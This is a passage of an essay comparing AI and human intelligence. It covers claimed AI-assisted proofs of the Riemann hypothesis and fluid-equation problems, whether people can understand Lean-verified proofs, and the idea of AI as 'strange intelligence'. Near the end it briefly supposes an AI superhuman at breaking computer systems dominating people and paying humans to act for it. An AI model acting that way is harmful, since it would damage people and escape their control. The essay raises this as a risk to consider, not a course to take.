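| A built-in sense for code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A surgeon can't copy herself, but she can teach. If every surgeon trains two more every five years, one surgeon becomes 2,187 after 35 years. A company could start that many copies of a model in an afternoon, so the main difference is speed. But twenty copies of one model may all make the same mistake, whereas Bostrom's twenty poodles could outvote a mistaken dog because they made their mistakes independently.

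Libraries and search engines supply most of what a person can't remember, but only if the person knows what to look for. A specialist who has never heard of a result in another field won't search for it.

According to Zhou (2026), in *The AI Era of Mathematics*, OpenAI used 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. The agents did about a hundred years of work in less than four days. A group of people could also do a hundred years of work, though they would lose time explaining things to one another. Agents that communicate by writing text lose time in the same way, so 10,000 of them are more like a huge, fast research group than one mind with a new faculty.

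The ability to edit one's own workings comes closest to a difference in kind between AI and people, though current models can hardly do it. People change their habits through practice, but they can't find the connections in their brains that hold a mistaken belief and correct only those. Developers change models by training them, and understand only part of what the models' parameters do.

The case that current AI has a sense for code is weaker, because current models learned to program by reading programs, much as they learned French. An AI with such a sense might gain only speed from it, since a patient programmer can work out by hand what a short program does, just as Morin worked out a way to turn a sphere inside out without seeing it.

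None of the five is clearly a difference in kind by itself. Together they might amount to one if a problem required more knowledge than any person, or any group people could realistically organise, could bring together.

### What AI proved

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A standard formula predicts about 78,628 primes below a million, and there are 78,498. The hypothesis implies that the formula's error never grows much faster than the square root of the number one counts up to. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. He wrote no paper, and the proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. That is probably more Lean code than people have ever written, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved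 math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026).

OpenAI had already proved a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, and released it in October among hundreds of other results. For the primes below 10²⁴, the full hypothesis limits the error in the standard estimate of how many there are to roughly 10¹², and OpenAI's version limits it to roughly 10²¹. Until then, mathematicians could not rule out an error that grows almost as fast as the range itself.

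AI also produced, or helped to produce, other major results that autumn.

- **The Navier–Stokes equations.** Whether these equations can break down is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a prize of $1 million. OpenAI's proof, released in September, shows that a fluid's speed can become infinite in a finite time when an outside force pushes it, as Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, explains. In November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University used AI to prove that the equations can also break down without such a force.
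- **The Euler equations.** These describe a fluid with no internal friction. Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu proved, again with a lot of help from AI, that they too can break down without an outside force. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, described both November results on the day Alpöge released the Riemann proof.
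- **Quantum Yang–Mills theory.** Part of another Millennium Prize problem is to prove that this theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. AI had made partial progress on this by late November, according to Zhou.

### How Alpöge and Claude found their proof

According to the journalist Konstantin Kakaes, whom Torres (2026) summarises in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, whereas Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated attempts.

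Alpöge wanted to adapt a method that Sergei Stepanov used in the 1960s to prove a version of the hypothesis for finite number systems. Stepanov counted points by constructing a polynomial that is zero many times over at each of them. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, so if it is zero ten times over at every point, there can be at most 100 points. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of being zero ten times over. Alpöge and Claude found a substitute in theta lifts, which carry highly symmetric functions from one setting to another. Claude suggested chaining about √x of these lifts for primes up to x. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) notes that this length struck Alpöge.

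The rest of the argument uses the zeta function, which encodes the primes. In its original form, the hypothesis is that all the zeros of this function, apart from some that are easy to find, lie on one vertical line. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the proof into three parts.

1. The chains of theta lifts show that, over certain very long ranges, a sum based on the primes never rises far above its expected value.
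2. A zero to the right of the line would push the sum above that limit somewhere in those ranges, so there are no such zeros.
3. The zeros are symmetrical about the line. If there are none to the right, there are none to the left.

In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes Alpöge's remark that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". But Alpöge chose the approach, so the proof is better evidence of what a mathematician and an AI can do together than of what AI can do alone, for which OpenAI's results from single prompts are better evidence.

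### Whether people could follow the proofs

The organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the Riemann proof the day after its release. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports checking all 175,187 files himself. The proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, and it also passed a second, independently written checker. But people did not understand it. "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true," said the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, whom McBurnett also quotes.

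Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, had rewritten the proof in about 76,000 lines. A reader who would need 16 years for the original could finish this version in less than four weeks. Alpöge's own guess about the original was "I bet most is unnecessary in the end" (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). The length of a first proof is therefore a poor guide to how much a mind must hold to understand the theorem.

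Explaining the proof is taking longer than shortening it. With the help of three AI systems, Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide that deduces the hypothesis from one central inequality, then reduces the inequality to thirteen statements that it doesn't prove. On 2 December, Holtz (2026) gave a short derivation of the theorem in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, but it also leaves out the hardest arithmetic. Less than two weeks after the announcement, mathematicians could follow how the rest of the proof depends on its hardest part, but they still relied on Lean for that part.

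Experts got much further with the AI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that they had worked through the proof within two weeks of its release. *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) sharpened the result in less than a week, and *Zero-free half-planes for Hecke L-functions over number fields and Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) extended it to other number systems later that month. When Claude produced an earlier result about the zeros of the zeta function, Lamzouri needed only three weeks to prepare a talk for a general mathematical audience, *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function*.

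These results count against step 2, because people could learn from the proofs and build on them, much as grandmasters learned some of AlphaZero's ideas. But the results don't show what people could have done unaided. For *Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using Q[i]* (2026), a mathematician supplied the idea, the model GPT-6.1 Sol wrote the initial proof, and the mathematician improved it.

Not all of the AI proofs were so instructive. Tao judged the Euler proof fit for people to read but thought the Navier–Stokes paper still needed proper rewriting. *Primes between 8th powers?* (2026) complains that most of the 722 preprints OpenAI had released by mid-October were unreadable. An unreadable proof is weak evidence that readers lack a faculty, though, because it may just be badly written. The Riemann proof was shortened, which suggests that bad writing was much of the problem there.

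### New ideas or new combinations

A proof that used a concept no mathematician could grasp would be strong evidence for step 5. Many people had expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to need at least some deep new idea. Zador recalls that in March 2026 Tao thought a proof would probably depend on mathematics that didn't exist yet, or on linking fields that nobody had linked. In October Tao said that AI still couldn't make progress on it. Alpöge announced the proof about five weeks later.

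So far, mathematicians have found new connections in these proofs but no new type of mathematics. On the day of the announcement, Tao wrote that the proof appeared to use the full power of modern developments in two large areas of number theory and geometry. The proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis needed no new concepts either. Alexander Dunn, one of the experts who studied it, told Quanta Magazine that it was "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Georgia Tech's *Dunn’s Research Contributes to OpenAI’s Proof of the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* notes that some of those ideas were his own. According to Tao, Alpöge and Buckmaster's Navier–Stokes proof follows one of the routes that experts already expected to work, which is to find an approximate solution by computer and then prove that an exact one lies close to it.

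People's failure to prove the Riemann hypothesis also looks worse than it was because the problem is so old. Torres quotes the number theorist Filippo Nuccio as saying that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. If he is right, then for more than a century after 1859 nobody had the mathematics this proof needs, however clever they were.

The proof combined an unusually broad range of ideas. Zador, who is not a mathematician, used Claude to sort the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields. The Riemann proof had steps in 12 fields, more than any of the others, and 29% of the links between its steps joined two different fields. These figures are rough, since Zador sorted the files automatically, largely by name. At 17 million lines, the proof may also include steps from fields it doesn't need, so it would be useful to repeat the analysis on the shorter version.

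A calculation shows why breadth is hard for people. Suppose every mathematician knows three of the 35 fields. There are 6,545 such sets, so the world's mathematicians could easily include an expert on each. But there are about 834 million sets of 12 fields. Four mathematicians could together cover any one of these, but it is difficult to know which four should meet, a problem that an AI that knows all 35 fields doesn't have.

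Teams may still reach such a proof by adding one field at a time, if each step looks promising to someone. If not, their lack of breadth could delay them for centuries. That would be an enormous difference, but still one of degree under the strict tests.

Mathematicians usually admire people who connect distant fields, so it would be odd to dismiss the same achievement in a machine as mere search. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*, the mathematician Steven Strogatz and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell discuss how an AI solved a geometry problem posed by Paul Erdős by connecting two areas of mathematics in a new way. Strogatz wondered whether a machine that knows everything and tries many connections will occasionally get lucky. Mitchell considers such a connection creative, but said that nobody knows how many wrong paths the machine tried first.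 A search that fails a million times can produce the same proof as an immediate insight.

### Finding a proof and checking one

It takes a few seconds on paper to check that 83 times 97 is 8,051. Someone given only 8,051 would have to test 23 primes, trying them in order, to find those two factors. If each factor had a hundred digits, a computer could still multiply them instantly, but it could not find them by trying primes before the Sun burned out. Proofs are also easier to check than to find, because a person or program checking one only has to follow the written steps, while someone looking for one has to choose each step from many possibilities, most of which lead nowhere.

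Computer scientists don't know whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. This question, known as P versus NP, is another of the Millennium Prize problems.

Being able to check a superior mind's work helps people bargain with it. They can accept the Riemann proof without trusting Alpöge or Claude, and a customer could agree to pay an AI for a proof only if it passed the checks. But checking doesn't let people match the finder's results, because they have nothing to check until the finder hands over a proof, and a rival might keep its proofs secret. It also doesn't make them much better at the next problem, since someone could confirm that all 175,187 files are valid without learning how to prove anything else.

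Even in mathematics, a computer can't do all the checking. Torres lists four questions that Buzzard wants people to ask about any AI proof in Lean.

1. Does the formal statement mean the same as the theorem in ordinary language?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove that formal statement?
4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean?

Programs can answer the last three, but someone who understands the theorem has to answer the first. That was easier for the Riemann proof because Lean's library already contained a statement of the hypothesis. Torres also describes work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written one. When the two differ in this way, a successful check of the code is not evidence that the written argument works.

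People also use AI to check proofs. On the day Alpöge released his proof, Ravi Vakil published another proposed proof, written by Alessandro Masullo without AI, in *Hurried Announcement* (2026). The mathematician Brian Conrad had studied it closely for months, and Vakil wrote that it looked good so far. About eight hours later, according to Torres, Vakil added that several people using AI models had reported problems in the 940-page draft. The speed is striking, though the reported problems may not be fatal to the proof.

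Outside mathematics, checking is usually much harder. No program can certify that a plan for running a power grid does only what its author says. People would have to test the plan or understand it, and testing it might mean handing over control of the grid.

### Competing to understand

Some philosophers and mathematicians think the contest should be about understanding. *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, by De Toffoli and Duede, argues that a proof must be something people can share, follow and gain insight from. By that definition, Claude hadn't yet helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November. But this changes what counts as winning rather than the competitors' abilities, as when the fruit buyer wanted cattle feed instead of ripe fruit. An engineer or codebreaker who needs only to know that a theorem is true can use it whether or not people understand the proof.

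Mathematics may have other reasons to change what it rewards. In September, Tao (2026) warned that an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem could spoil it as a source of further advances. People had expected to learn more from working on the problem than from its answer. McBurnett quotes Tao's proposal that mathematicians give less credit for being first to prove something and more for explaining and improving proofs. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) similarly suggests that producing proofs may no longer be what holds mathematics back.

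However, understanding may not remain a human speciality. Claude helped shorten the Riemann proof more than 200-fold in five days, and three AI systems helped Rubinstein explain it. Several AI systems may soon rival a mathematician who wants to be the best at explaining the theorem, though she has no rival if she only wants to understand it for herself.

### Choosing experiments and inventing methods

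Scientific research is a useful comparison because it has no equivalent of Lean. A researcher has to decide which experiments to pay for before knowing how any of them will turn out.

In a hypothetical contest, an AI and 20 scientists, each working alone, tackle the same problem. The AI solves it with 100 hours of computing, while the best scientist needs 200. The AI has chosen its experiments better than any of the scientists, but the difference is one of degree, because the best scientist also solves the problem. Since the scientists work alone, the contest doesn't show how the AI would compare with a good research team.

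Suppose an AI is asked to invent a method as good as one that scientists recently published. Perhaps 50 research groups looked for such a method, each with a one in 50 chance of finding it, and one succeeded. An AI as good as those groups would fail 49 times out of 50, and it would seem hopeless to anyone who compared it only with the successful group. Failing this test once is therefore weak evidence that AI lacks a faculty people have.

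An AI system's success can also be misleading. Mitchell told Quanta Magazine about a system that seemed very good at reasoning about diagrams in scientific papers. A control experiment showed that it could answer the questions without seeing the diagrams, because something in the wording was associated with the right answers.

She compared this with Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when he couldn't see the questioner, or when the questioner didn't know the answer. Hans had been reading people's faces to tell when to stop, which was a remarkable ability but not arithmetic.

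Skill at research also matters to whether AI could improve itself by editing its own workings. A model with full access to its own weights would gain little without knowing which changes would help, and it would have to choose and interpret experiments to find out.

### Strange intelligence

Chatbots have far outperformed people at some tasks while struggling with others that most adults find very easy, such as counting. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that we should expect such unevenness. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and general intelligence as the capacity to do so for many types of goal in many environments. Because there are countless goals and environments, and no correct way to weight them, they conclude that no single scale ranks all minds by intelligence.

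Which mind wins can depend on how much each task counts. In an invented example, an AI scores 10 for proving theorems, 4 for inventing research methods and 1 for folding laundry, while a person scores 4, 7 and 9. If all three tasks count equally, the person wins by 20 points to 15. If theorems count three times as much as each of the other tasks, the AI wins by 35 to 28 with the same scores.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence familiar and AI's strange, because AI combines superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make. For instance, a change to a photograph that people don't notice can cause a program to name the wrong object. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject the common criticism that such mistakes prove the program never understood anything. They point out that people still count as intelligent even though optical illusions fool them, and that those mistakes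 might look silly to another type of mind. They also argue that a high score on an IQ test doesn't show that a program has the other abilities that usually go with such a score in people.

This view makes step 1 easier to accept, because minds with different designs will probably each have abilities that the other lacks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some advantages over AI for as long as the two are built differently. They think AI is more likely to have remarkable strengths and serious weaknesses than to outperform people at virtually everything.

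An AI doesn't have to be better at everything to dominate people. Sharks can sense electric fields in water and people can't, yet people catch sharks in enormous numbers. There may be no correct way to rank people and sharks in general, but a particular contest gives some abilities far more weight than others. A machine that was superhuman at finding flaws in computer systems could do great damage even if it couldn't fold a shirt, and it could pay people to do the tasks it couldn't.

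Weaknesses matter when an opponent can exploit them, as the amateurs who beat KataGo showed. The philosopher Susan Schneider, whose work Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on, sees a danger in waiting for AI to become like us first. People who expect AI to reach ordinary human ability before surpassing it may take its odd mistakes as a sign that there is plenty of time left.
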